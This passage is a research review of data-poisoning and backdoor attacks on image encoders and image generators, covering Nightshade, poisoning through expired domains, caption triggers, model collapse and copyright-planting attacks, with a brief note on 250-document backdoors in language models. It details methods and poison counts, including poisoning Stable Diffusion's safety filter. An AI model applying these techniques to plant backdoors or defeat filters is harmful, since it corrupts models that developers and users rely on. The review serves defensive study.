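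The best placement for the patch depended on the number of poisoned images. With 75 images, a patch always placed in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a randomly placed patch gave almost zero. Above 300 images, random placement worked much better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test image. Even a 4 × 4 pixel patch had some effect, but a 2 × 2 patch did not.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. Many current image encoders are several times larger, so this trend may not hold at their size.

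### Why later papers report near-perfect success

Huang and colleagues write that poisoning 0.01% of the data gives an "almost perfect" success rate. With the patch trigger, the attack on their model succeeded 100% of the time, twice the rate that Carlini and Terzis reported. Both teams used the same poisoning rate and a ResNet-50 image encoder, but other parts of their setups differed.

The captions are probably the main reason. Huang and colleagues used template sentences such as "a photo of a banana" for the poisoned pairs and tested the model with the same kind of sentence, so the model learned to link the patch to almost exactly the text used in the test. Carlini and Terzis deliberately avoided this in their backdoor experiments and used only captions from the training data, because a real attacker may not know how people will use the model.

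Huang and colleagues always chose "banana" as the target class, partly because the word is frequent in CC3M, whereas Carlini and Terzis drew their target classes at random. The teams also used different optimisers and learning rates. Many of CC3M's links had expired by the time Huang and colleagues downloaded it, leaving them with 2.3 million pairs, so their 0.01% was only about 230 poisoned images. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

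The "almost perfect" result also doesn't extend to every trigger or model. For less visible triggers, such as a photo filter or a faint overlay, Huang and colleagues used ten times as much poison, 0.1%, after a rough search for the lowest rate that worked well. At that rate, success on ResNet-50 ranged from 67% to 98%. They also used 0.1% for the patch on a vision transformer, a newer type of image encoder, and reached 99.8%. Clean-label poison, with the patch only on photos whose captions already mentioned bananas, worked 95% of the time on ResNet-50 but 19% on the transformer.

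### A test with 400 million pairs

CC3M is small compared with the datasets that companies use, and Carlini and Terzis let the attacker choose the captions. Carlini and colleagues avoided both simplifications in their study of expired domains. They selected images from LAION-400M that an attacker could have controlled by buying domains for at most $1,000 in total. They replaced those images in their own copy of the dataset and left the captions unchanged.

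For the first of two tests, they chose ten ImageNet classes, including "apple". For each class, they found 1,000 image-caption pairs with the class name in the caption and replaced every image with the same unrelated picture. The poisoned pairs for each class made up 0.00025% of the dataset (the paper's appendix gives a figure ten times too low). The trained model gave six of the ten pictures the class label the attacker wanted.

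The attacker could not control the captions, but this did little harm to the attack, because 1,000 web captions that mention apples are already varied. It did limit her targets to class names that appear in at least 1,000 captions on cheap expired domains, which rules out rare words.

The other test targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which blocks sexual and other unsafe pictures. The filter blocks a picture if its CLIP embedding is too similar to any of a list of unsafe concepts. The team picked ten harmless pictures and put each one in place of 1,000 images with captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe. With the poisoned CLIP model, the filter blocked nine of the ten. An attacker could use this to suppress, say, a company's logo or a politician's portrait. The team didn't test whether poison could also make the filter let unsafe pictures through.

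All 20 attacks shared a single trained model, since training CLIP at this scale is expensive. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. The test is good evidence that targeted poisoning can work in a dataset of this size, but it gives only a rough idea of how often. It also doesn't show the minimum number of images an attacker would need, because the team tested only one number, 1,000.

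### Poisoning through the captions

An attacker who publishes her own web pages can also write the alt-text captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies how to make these captions more effective. An ordinary caption about a hare may also mention snow, a fence and the evening light, and these details move the caption's embedding away from "hare". The method therefore searches for captions whose background details fit the class.

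To find the background part of a caption, a program deletes up to a fixed number of words in every possible combination. From the remaining texts *S*, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{sim}(S, \text{image}) - \text{sim}(S, \text{class})$$

This text describes the picture well but contains little information about the class. The program does the same for every caption and ranks the captions by how close their background parts still are to the class. More than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 captions in a collection of a million pairs, so a text generator then writes new captions based on the best ones. Finally, the program keeps the captions that share the fewest words.

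Yao and colleagues trained CLIP on 1 million pairs from CC3M and attacked 24 photos with 35 captions each. The model misclassified 23 of the photos as intended, compared with 15 for an earlier method that used existing captions. When the researchers skipped the step that removes similar captions, the number fell from 23 to 20. This fits Carlini and Terzis's argument for varied captions, although the difference is only three photos.

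The team also planted triggers in text. CLIP can search a collection for the images that best match a written query. The team paired 20 boat photos with five captions each about other things, and added the rare word "zx" to every caption. With these 100 poisoned pairs in the training data, a boat was the top result for 93% of queries that contained "zx". The rate rose to 99% with 50 boat photos and the trigger "Please return high-quality results", a sentence an ordinary user could plausibly type. On a million pairs from YFCC, whose captions are noisier, the rates were 71% for the word and 79% for the sentence.

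Like other poison that relies on alt-text, these captions are a danger only to developers who don't recaption their images.

### Does the share or the number matter?

Larger datasets would be safer if an attack needed a fixed share of the training data, because the attacker would have to plant more pairs, but not if it needed only a fixed number of pairs. The main results are below, with some shares and numbers calculated from dataset sizes.

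| Experiment | Training set | Poisoned samples | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, one photo, last layer only | 1,801 | 1 | 0.06% | 100% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, one photo, all layers | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | up to 60% |
| Yao and colleagues, one photo | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 96% |
| Carlini and Terzis, one photo | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis, one photo | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
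| Carlini and colleagues, one photo | 400 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |
| Carlini and Terzis, patch trigger | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues, patch trigger | 2.3 million | 230 | 0.01% | 100% |

The shares of training data that must be poisoned to misclassify a single photo differ by a factor of about 1,000. Carlini and Terzis say that the earlier clean-label attacks they compare with their own needed to poison 1% of the training data on average, and they include the work of Shafahi and colleagues among these. But the feature-collision attacks by Shafahi and colleagues needed 0.1% or less, which was only 1 to 50 images. CLIP looks much easier to poison partly because its training sets are much larger.

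The rows differ in too many ways to settle the question, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change only the size of the dataset. Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisoned images with the patch trigger and varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 poisoned images, it was just as strong up to 1 million pairs but weaker at 2 and 3 million. The attack seems to need a minimum number of poisoned samples, which rises somewhat as the dataset grows. Above that minimum, more clean data makes little difference.

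Yao and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the share of poisoned captions constant while they enlarged the dataset. The success rate rose quickly until there were enough poisoned captions and then levelled off, so the share was not the only thing that mattered.

Language models show a similar pattern. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at each size, even though the largest training set had more than 40 times as much text as the smallest.

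The absolute number of poisoned pairs is therefore a better guide to the danger than their share of the data, at least for backdoors. A likely reason is that no clean pair contains the attacker's patch, so adding millions of clean pairs doesn't teach the model that the patch means something else. The model also trains on each poisoned pair once in every pass through the data, however many clean pairs there are.

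The evidence is more mixed for a single photo. Carlini and Terzis ran two experiments with the same share of poisoned pairs, and the one with more pairs had a lower success rate. YFCC's noisier captions may explain this, since Yao and colleagues also needed more poison on that dataset.

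## How can a few hundred images change what a word means to an image generator?

An image generator may train on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, but only a small fraction of them relate to any given word. An attacker who wants the model to draw cats for the prompt "dog" only has to outweigh the clean pairs about dogs. This is much easier than the size of the dataset suggests, though it is harder than planting a backdoor, because no clean pairs contradict a backdoor's trigger.

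Nearly all the evidence comes from one group at the University of Chicago. Shan and colleagues developed Nightshade there. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Ding, Li and colleagues tried to explain why a generator stops working altogether when someone corrupts many words at once. Four researchers worked on both papers.

### Few pictures per word

Shan and colleagues use the term "concept sparsity" for the small number of training pairs associated with each word. They counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, which they describe as having 600 million pairs. Over 92% of the nouns each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions (0.04%). "Dragon", a popular word in prompts, appeared in about 294,000 (0.049%).

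A picture captioned with a close synonym also affects what the model draws for "dragon", so the team counted captions with related words too. They treated two words as related if the distance between their CLIP text embeddings was below 4.8, a threshold based on measurements of synonyms. Captions with "dragon" or a related word make up 0.104% of the dataset, or about 624,000 pairs.

In a comparison of concepts, those that appeared less often in the training data were easier to poison. A concept's frequency predicted the attack's success better when the count included related words, which makes sense if clean pictures of wolves and puppies reinforce what a model has learned about dogs.

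Sparsity explains why an attacker doesn't need to poison a large share of the whole dataset, but not how a few hundred images could outweigh 624,000 others, which depends on when the poisoned images enter training.

### Pictures with the wrong captions

The simplest attack uses dirty-label poison, such as cat pictures with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues tried this on 121 concepts, both everyday objects and art styles, attacking one at a time.

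One target model was a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The training set contained an average of 2,260 clean pairs related to each concept. With 500 poisoned pairs, or 0.05% of the training set, the attack succeeded 82% of the time according to human judges and 77% according to a CLIP classifier. With 1,000 pairs, the rates rose to 98% and 92%.

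The other targets were three pretrained generators, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd. With 750 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time, and with 1,000 pairs, more than 90%, even though the models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pairs.

A few hundred images are probably enough because the team poisoned an update, not the original training. They continued training each model on about 100,000 clean pairs plus the poisoned ones (the appendix gives 50,000 clean pairs instead). If the clean pairs in the update have the same mix of subjects as LAION-Aesthetics, only about 160 of the 100,000 relate to an average concept. The 750 poisoned pairs then outnumber the relevant clean ones by more than four to one. The 986,000 earlier pictures affect the result only through the model's existing weights, which the update can change.

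### How Nightshade makes its images

Dirty-label poison requires hundreds of image-caption pairs per word, and its false captions are easy to spot. Nightshade needs fewer pairs because it chooses captions and pictures that affect the model more strongly, and it is harder to spot because it hides the wrong content in a perturbation of the image.

The attacker starts with a collection of ordinary dog photos and their captions. A text encoder scores each caption by how similar its embedding is to that of the word "dog". The attacker keeps the 5,000 highest-scoring captions and draws a random sample from them. This favours captions that are mainly about dogs. A long caption about a dog, a vintage car and a beach would spread the poison's effect over several words.

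She then needs pictures of the wrong subject, which Shan and colleagues call anchor images. She prompts an image generator for "a photo of a cat" rather than collecting photos from the web. Web photos of cats differ in background, lighting and pose, so some of their effects on the model would cancel out. Generated ones tend to show typical cats that resemble each other, so the poisoned samples push the model's weights in much the same direction.

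Finally, she takes the dog photo $x_t$ that belongs to each chosen caption, pairs it with an anchor image $x_a$, and searches for a perturbation δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x_t+\delta) - F(x_a)\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\big(\text{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\ 0\big)$$

*F* is the generator's image encoder. The first term makes the latent of the altered dog photo resemble that of the cat. The second term uses LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, designed to agree with human judgement. This term is zero as long as the altered photo stays within the limit *p*, which the team set to 0.07, and adds a penalty beyond it. The number α sets how heavy the penalty is.

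The result looks like a dog photo and has an accurate caption, so it is clean-label poison. But the diffusion network trains on the image's latent rather than its pixels, and this latent resembles a cat's. Because the latent is paired with a dog caption, the network lowers its error by producing something more like a cat when the caption mentions dogs.

This resembles the feature collision attack that Shafahi and colleagues used against classifiers, which became much weaker when training updated all layers. Latent diffusion models usually lack this protection. As Ding and colleagues point out, developers keep the image encoder fixed while training the rest of the model, so the altered photo's latent stays close to the cat's throughout training.

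The attacker needs an encoder to optimise against, and the developer may use a different one. Shan and colleagues tested this by creating the poison with one of their four models and training another on it. The success rate was lower than with the same model for both, but it was at least 72% for every combination.

### What 50, 100 or 200 images can do

The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 Nightshade images, and more than 84% of the time with 200. The plain dirty-label attack needed several times as many image-caption pairs for comparable results. Putting the poisoned word into a longer prompt, such as one asking for the object in a rainforest or in the style of a famous painter, made little difference.

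These rates leave out some of the damage, because a picture that the classifier still recognises as a dog may have six legs. When Shan and colleagues asked people to rate the pictures that still showed the right concept, the raters found only 40% usable after 25 poisoned samples and 20% after 50.

After the team continued training a poisoned model on 200,000 randomly chosen clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Concept sparsity may explain this. By the same arithmetic as before, only about 330 of those pairs relate to an average concept, so most of the extra training doesn't involve the corrupted word. A developer who knew which word to repair could choose clean pairs about it, but this result doesn't show how well that would work.

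A later experiment suggests that Nightshade can be weaker than these figures imply. Ding and colleagues used its released code to make 40 images for each of 100 concepts, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs that included these 4,000. Of the pictures the model generated for the poisoned words, 81% matched the prompt, compared with 90% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. Ding and colleagues used slightly fewer samples per word, attacked many words at once and measured success differently, by whether a picture's CLIP similarity to its prompt exceeded a fixed threshold. Even with these differences, one would expect 40 images to have a larger effect if 50 reliably redirect a word.

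### Spread to related words

Poisoning "dog" also damages pictures of puppies, huskies and wolves, even if no poisoned caption contains those words. Shan and colleagues call this "bleed-through". The generator receives each word as an embedding from its text encoder, and related words have similar embeddings, so the network can't easily change its response to "dog" without also changing its response to "puppy". *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same explanation, though it takes the finding from the Nightshade paper.

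The team measured how far the effect spread in SDXL by sorting 2,000 words by their distance from the poisoned one. With 100 poisoned samples, the attack worked on the closest few words about three quarters of the time, only slightly less often than on the poisoned word itself. It worked about a fifth of the time on more distant words, and about 5% of the time on the large majority, which had no clear relation to the poisoned word. Adding more poisoned samples spread the effect to more words.

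The same happens with art styles. After the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on prompts that named Michael Whelan, a painter known for fantasy covers, although the prompts didn't mention the style. A user therefore can't always avoid the poison by choosing a synonym. An attack on one word can also harm results for artists and subjects that the attacker never considered.

The advantages an attacker gets from spread and sparsity partly conflict. Poisoning a word with many close neighbours in meaning can damage more words, but clean pictures of those neighbours also make the word harder to poison.

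### How far does the 2% rule go?

Shan and colleagues varied the number of clean pairs used to train their model from scratch. The number of poisoned samples needed for a successful attack rose roughly in proportion to the number of clean pairs related to the concept, averaging about 2% of that number. For an average concept with 2,260 related clean pairs, that is about 45 images, close to the 50 that worked in most attempts.

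With the backdoors described earlier, extra clean pairs made little difference. Here they contain the attacked word, so they counteract the poison.

The table below applies the 2% to "dragon". The last two rows are extrapolations, since nobody has tested the rule on these cases.

| Training run | Clean pairs related to the concept | 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Average concept, 1 million pairs, from scratch | 2,260 | 45 |
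| "Dragon", 600 million pairs, from scratch | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| "Dragon", update of 100,000 pairs | 104 | 2 |

If the rule holds at 600 million pairs, an attacker who wants to corrupt "dragon" while a company trains its model from scratch needs about 12,500 altered images. That is 0.002% of the dataset, but far more than a few hundred, and all of them have to point towards the same wrong subject. Ding and colleagues say that LAION-Aesthetics has 120 million pairs, not 600 million, which would lower the estimate to about 2,500.

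The 2% rule gives far too low a number for the update. Two poisoned images would hardly overwrite what a model has learned from hundreds of thousands of dragon images. The pretrained models in the experiments needed 50 to 200, which is between half and twice the number of clean dragon pairs in the update. The 2% comes from a model that learned its clean and poisoned pairs together, so it shouldn't be applied to a model that already knows the word.

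There is therefore good evidence that a few hundred images can change what a word means when a model is trained further on a small dataset, but weak evidence that they can do so when a model is trained from scratch on web-scale data. Duan and colleagues likewise list Nightshade among the attacks on fine-tuning. A larger update would also be harder to poison, because one with 10 million image-text pairs would contain about 10,400 related to dragons, a hundred times as many as in the experiments.

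An attacker would also have to get her images into the update, whereas Shan and colleagues put theirs there directly. Suppose a developer draws 100,000 pairs at random from a pool of 600 million. Each image in the pool has a 1 in 6,000 chance of being selected, so the attacker would need about 600,000 altered images in the pool to get 100 into the update. Her chances are much better if the developer collects only recent pictures or pictures about a narrow subject, such as fantasy art.

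### When every word stops working

Poisoning one word has little effect on unrelated words, but poisoning many words at once damages those too. Shan and colleagues poisoned up to 500 concepts in SDXL with 100 samples each. With 250 concepts poisoned, the model produced worse pictures than AttnGAN, a generator from 2017, even for prompts unrelated to the poisoned words. With 500, the quality scores were close to those of random noise.

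Collapsing the whole model took much more poison than attacking a single word. The team used 25,000 poisoned samples to target 250 concepts. That is about a fifth of the training data if the update had 100,000 clean pairs, and a third if it had 50,000. The abstract contrasts Nightshade with traditional poisoning, which "typically require[s] poison samples approaching 20% of the training set". This contrast holds for attacks on a single word but not for the collapse of the whole model.

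Ding and colleagues studied this collapse, which they call model implosion, in more detail. They first targeted a single word, mixing 200 poisoned samples into a fine-tuning set of 20,000 pairs so that Stable Diffusion 1.5 would draw chandeliers for "bird". The poisoned model's cross-attention map for "bird", which marks the parts of a picture that the word influences, showed the outline of a chandelier. In another model, which they poisoned to draw bicycles for "fish", the map for "bird" still showed a bird, so the model had learned one wrong association and kept the others.

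As the team increased the number of concepts poisoned at once from 100 to 500, the maps for "seashell" and "balloon", which it had not poisoned, turned into scattered noise, and the pictures became meaningless. For prompts with two objects, the maps for the two words also became nearly identical, so the model no longer separated the objects.

The table below shows how often images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 still matched their prompts. Each poisoned concept had 40 samples in a fine-tuning set of 50,000 pairs. The team tested 1,000 words, at least half of them unpoisoned.

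| Poisoned concepts | Poisoned pairs | Share of training set | Matches after dirty-label poison | Matches after clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 8% | 65% | 73% |
| 250 | 10,000 | 20% | 43% | 62% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 40% | 36% | 57% |

Pictures for unpoisoned words got worse by about as much as those for poisoned words. When the dirty-label attack poisoned 500 concepts, 34% of the pictures for unpoisoned words matched the prompt, compared with 37% for poisoned words. Related meanings explain only part of this, because 78% of the unpoisoned test words had no synonym among the candidates for poisoning. Whether the poisoned words were common or rare also made little difference.

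Other base models responded differently to poisoning. With 100 concepts poisoned, 85% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 still matched their prompts by CLIP score, but the share that passed a test of visual appeal fell from 95% to 29%. Many were just a block of one colour. SDXL's match rate fell from 88% to 56%. Ding and colleagues suspect that these two models can't turn a meaningless latent into anything recognisable because training on high-quality images made their image encoders or decoders less stable, but they didn't test this separately.

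Models trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs also declined, from 76% to 52% when 500 concepts were poisoned. The paper is unclear about how many poisoned samples this took. Its general formula gives 120 per concept, or 40% of the training set, while its description of this experiment gives 40 per concept.

### Why the model might collapse

Ding and colleagues explain the collapse by treating training as a problem of matching two maps, one of all possible captions and one of all possible pictures, each arranged so that similar items lie close together. The generator has to learn from its training pairs which place on the picture map belongs to each place on the caption map. This is easier when each caption seems to fit its picture and when similar captions have similar pictures.

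The team measures how hard a training set *T* of *N* pairs makes this task with a quantity they call alignment difficulty:

$$AD(T) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i, y_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its caption, and each *D* is a distance between CLIP embeddings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first sum is the average mismatch between an image and its own caption. The second compares pairs of examples and increases when similar captions go with very different pictures, as when two captions are both about birds but one picture shows a bird and the other a chandelier. The weight α, unrelated to the α in Nightshade's formula, is 0.8 in the main experiments, so the first sum gets more weight.

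Poisoning a single concept hardly changes this number. It rises by at most about α times the poisoning rate, or 0.008 for the 200 bird samples among 20,000 pairs. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model can learn the poisoned data as easily as clean data, and so learns the wrong meaning of "bird" without losing the meaning of other words.

Many poisoned concepts interfere with each other. Suppose the poison ties "bird" to chandeliers, "lamp" to horses and "horse" to hats. The word "chandelier" isn't poisoned, but pictures of chandeliers now also come with captions about birds, and the related word "lamp" is paired with pictures of horses. With hundreds of such links, almost every word has related words that shift its meaning in conflicting ways. The team proposes that the network can't fit all these associations and settles on a weighted average of them, such as a mix of a horse, a lamp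 and a chandelier that isn't a picture of anything.

Ding and colleagues prove that, if different concepts are cleanly separated, some arrangement of the poison makes alignment difficulty rise with the number of poisoned concepts. The claim that the model collapses once this difficulty exceeds its capacity is a conjecture, and the theory gives no threshold for the collapse.

The measurements support the conjecture less than the paper suggests. In the dirty-label experiments, the average mismatch between images and captions rose from 0.514 to 0.703, almost exactly in proportion to the poisoning rate. The second sum, which should capture conflicts between concepts, fell slightly, from 0.149 to 0.144. Ding and colleagues think this is because randomly chosen targets partly cancelled each other out. With the second sum nearly constant, alignment difficulty in these experiments was little more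 than a measure of how much of the data was poisoned, so its close correlation with damage is unsurprising.

Alignment difficulty also doesn't measure the two kinds of poison on the same scale. Clean-label poison for 500 concepts had a slightly lower alignment difficulty than dirty-label poison for 100 concepts (0.465 versus 0.470), but it did more damage, with 57% of pictures matching their prompts compared with 65%. This is probably because the team computed the difficulty with CLIP, while the perturbation targets the generator's own encoder. CLIP still represents the poisoned image mostly as a bird, while the generator's encoder represents it as something close to a chandelier.

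Each concept had the same number of poisoned samples, so the total amount of poison grew with the number of concepts. The main experiments therefore can't separate the effect of many conflicting concepts from the effect of a lot of bad data. A better test would hold the total at 20,000 poisoned pairs and spread them over 5, 50 or 500 concepts.

The closest experiment to such a test used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 tiny images in ten classes. Ding and colleagues added 3,000 mislabelled pairs for each class they poisoned. With eight classes poisoned, about a third of the training data was wrong, but the model still drew the other two classes correctly 87% of the time. This supports the idea that collapse requires a variety of concepts. The evidence is noisy, though, because accuracy on the other eight classes fell from 96% to 62% when only two were poisoned.

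On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the model did collapse. Accuracy on unpoisoned classes fell from 74% to 57% with 50 poisoned classes and to 19% with 100. But the fine-tuning set had only 5,000 pairs from 100 classes, so with 100 poisoned classes every pair was mislabelled, and the drop to 19% is unsurprising.

### Other groups and newer generators

A limited search found no independent replication of Nightshade's main results and no test of the attack on a generator released in 2025 or 2026. These gaps matter more than usual because the group that developed Nightshade also distributes it to artists, and so has an interest in its success.

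The closest outside work is *Customization under Fire* (2026), which uses Nightshade as one of seven baselines for a new attack. The attack poisons LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a generator a new style or subject. Users share these files on sites such as Civitai. The researchers created the poisoned LoRAs on DreamShaper, a popular community model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This tests what happens when someone downloads a poisoned add-on, not whether altered pictures on the web can corrupt a base model.

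The best evidence for newer designs is indirect. The captioner attack by Wu and colleagues also worked on FLUX, so a transformer-based generator can learn wrong meanings for words from a small dataset. But the poisoned images had mismatched captions (dirty-label) by the time they reached FLUX, so the result doesn't show whether Nightshade's accurately captioned images would work on it.

Newer generators may respond differently to poisoning. Nightshade's perturbation depends on the image encoder, and a 72% success rate across four older models is weak evidence about an encoder designed later. The theory of the collapse also assumes cross-attention from a fixed text encoding, which many newer generators do not use. They might separate conflicting concepts better or worse than SDXL does. A small first test would be to add the same 40 samples per concept to an update of one of these models.

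## How are hidden triggers, logos and copied works planted in image generators?

Concept poisoning corrupts the images that everyone gets for an ordinary word, so users are likely to notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can plant something narrower, such as a response to a secret word, a company logo that appears on backpacks and mugs, or a near-copy of one protected picture. How realistic such an attack is depends on what the attacker has to control. Adding image-text pairs to a dataset that someone else trains on is much easier than training a model and getting people to download it.

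### Attacks that need control of training

Early backdoor attacks on diffusion models needed control of the training process, so an attacker could not carry them out just by uploading pictures to the web. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) retrained the text encoder so that one unusual character in the prompt, such as an emoji, makes the generator follow a hidden description instead of the prompt. BadDiffusion, from *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), changes the denoising process so that the model generates the attacker's picture when the noise it starts from contains a trigger.

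Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023) presented the BadT2I attack in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. They made Stable Diffusion respond to a trigger in the prompt by adding a patch of pixels, swapping one object for another or changing the style. The attack takes more than the data poisoning named in the title, because the team also fine-tuned the model themselves, with an extra loss term that kept its behaviour on clean prompts close to the original's. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, therefore count BadT2I among the attacks that change the training pipeline.

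### Triggers and biases planted through data alone

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, changed only the training data. As in BadNets, they pasted a patch on some training images and gave them captions for the wrong class. The trained generator drew pictures that didn't match the prompt. It also reproduced the patch, which was more common in the generated pictures than in the training images. This "trigger amplification", as Pan and colleagues call it, helps defenders because a patch that is rare in the training set is easier to find in a batch of generated pictures.

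An attacker can also plant a bias. *Injecting Bias in Text-to-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes triggers made of several ordinary words that must appear together. A generator poisoned this way might draw every doctor reading a chart as a man but treat other prompts about doctors normally. The pictures fit their prompts, so a user has no reason to suspect anything. Even someone who noticed the pattern would struggle to prove an attack, since clean generators have biases too.

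Duan and colleagues describe this attack as injecting data only, while *Customization under Fire* calls it a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the target model's internals. Both descriptions can be true if the attacker uses that knowledge to design the injected samples.

Duan and colleagues ran the method, under the name B², as a comparison for their own attack on preference data. They tried to plant six associations, such as "CEO" with baldness and "old" with eyeglasses, apparently by poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data. The planted feature appeared in 53% to 97% of SDXL's pictures, compared with 2% to 27% before poisoning. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses the newer transformer design, it appeared in 63% to 95%. Nightshade, which they tested on the same six associations, reached 44% to 94% across the two models. This is some independent evidence that Nightshade works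 on a transformer-based generator, although the task was to add a feature rather than replace a whole subject.

### Reassembling a protected picture

Wang and colleagues imagine an attacker who owns the copyright to a picture and wants to sue a company that trains image generators. The company hasn't trained on her picture, so she has to make the model reproduce it without putting it in the training data. Their method, SilentBadDiffusion, splits the picture into parts and spreads them across many harmless-looking images.

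Suppose the picture shows a fox in a yellow raincoat holding a paper lantern beside a crooked streetlamp. A vision-language model lists the main parts with a short description of each, and a segmentation model cuts them out. A language model writes new captions that contain one or more of the descriptions, such as "a scarecrow in a yellow raincoat with wooden buttons". An inpainting model, which fills in missing areas of a picture, then paints a matching scene around the cut-out raincoat. Other images may place the lantern in a shop window and the streetlamp on a beach. Each image matches its caption, so this is clean-label poison.

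After training, the attacker enters a prompt that contains all the descriptions. The model has learned what each part looks like, and it combines them into something close to the original. Wang and colleagues write the attacker's goal as two conditions:

$$F\big(M(y),\,x\big) > \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{p \in P} F(p, x) < \tau$$

Here *x* is the protected picture, *y* the trigger prompt, *M* the poisoned model and *P* the set of poisoned images. *F* measures how similar two pictures are. The first condition requires the model's output to be a recognisable copy, and the second requires every poisoned image to clearly differ from the original. If an image fails the second condition, the program makes a new one.

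For *F* the team used SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images, and counted a score above 0.5 as infringement. The poisoned images scored below this threshold. With pictures of Pokémon as targets, the most similar poisoned image scored 0.44 on average, while the most similar clean image in the dataset scored 0.49. A filter that looks for copies of the protected picture would therefore be more likely to remove a clean image than a poisoned one. But a low score doesn't settle whether an image infringes copyright, because each poisoned image contains a piece cut from the protected work, and a court might consider a distinctive enough piece to be a copy in itself.

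### How much poison does the copy take?

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on poisoned data in 20 trials, each with a different protected picture, and generated 100 images per trial with the trigger prompt. When the protected pictures and the 842 clean images all showed Pokémon, 9% of the outputs were copies at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 37% were copies at a rate of 15%. With Midjourney-generated protected pictures and 3,000 clean images from LAION, the corresponding figures were 17% and 55%.

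These rates are far higher than an attacker could reach in a web-scale dataset, so the team also lowered the rates by adding more clean images, this time from COYO-700M, while keeping the number of poisoned images at 118 on average.

| Clean images | Average poisoning rate | Outputs that were copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.3% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

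The patch backdoors in CLIP stayed about equally strong when the training set grew, but in this attack twelve times as many clean images cut the success rate by a factor of more than 20. One likely reason is that many clean images contain raincoats and streetlamps, and the model learns from them that these can look different. With 10,000 clean images and 59 poisoned ones, the model produced copies 7% of the time. With 36 poisoned images it did so 4% of the time, and six had no effect.

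A rate of 1% can still be enough for this attacker, because she chooses the prompt and needs only one good copy as evidence. She can generate a thousand pictures and keep the best. The rate beyond 60,000 clean images is unknown, but if the trend continued, copies would soon become too rare to find.

Repetition also helped the attack. In the main experiments, the first copy appeared after an average of 32 to 61 passes through the training data. That many passes is plausible when someone fine-tunes a model on a few hundred pictures, but developers of large base models typically show each image far fewer times. The results therefore apply more to fine-tuning on small datasets than to training a base model.

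Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could get her images into the training set by buying expired web addresses, hosting the images there and changing the captions to match. But a new owner of an address can change only the picture, not the caption in the published dataset. To supply her own captions, she would have to publish new pages and wait for the next crawl. Even then, a developer who recaptions images might replace "a yellow raincoat with wooden buttons" with "a yellow coat", which could weaken the link between the phrase and the cut-out. Nobody appears to have tested this.

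A lawsuit could also fail if the company found the planted images and traced them to the owner. Wang and colleagues say the attacker has to avoid detection before the model is released, but a trial would give the company a reason to search its data for the source of the copy.

### Are stronger models easier to poison?

SilentBadDiffusion relies on the model's ability to combine several described objects in one picture, so Wang and colleagues expected better models to be easier to attack. They compared five versions of Stable Diffusion at a poisoning rate of 10%.

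| Version | Copies, Pokémon targets | Copies, Midjourney targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.57% | 18.14% |
| 1.2 | 13.43% | 32.52% |
| 1.3 | 30.95% | 44.62% |
| 1.4 | 32.85% | 47.61% |
| 1.5 | 31.43% | 45.47% |

The rate rose with each version up to 1.4, and the first copy appeared earlier in training. Version 1.5 was slightly less vulnerable than 1.4. Wang and colleagues note that this fits an earlier evaluation that rated 1.5 marginally worse at combining concepts.

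The comparison supports the paper's explanation, but the five models share a 2022 architecture and differ mainly in how long they trained on LAION images. "Stronger" here therefore means trained for longer, and the results don't support a claim as broad as the paper's title. Newer generators follow long prompts much better, so they may well be more vulnerable to this attack, but testing that would mean running the attack on models such as FLUX or Qwen-Image.

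### Adding a logo without any trigger

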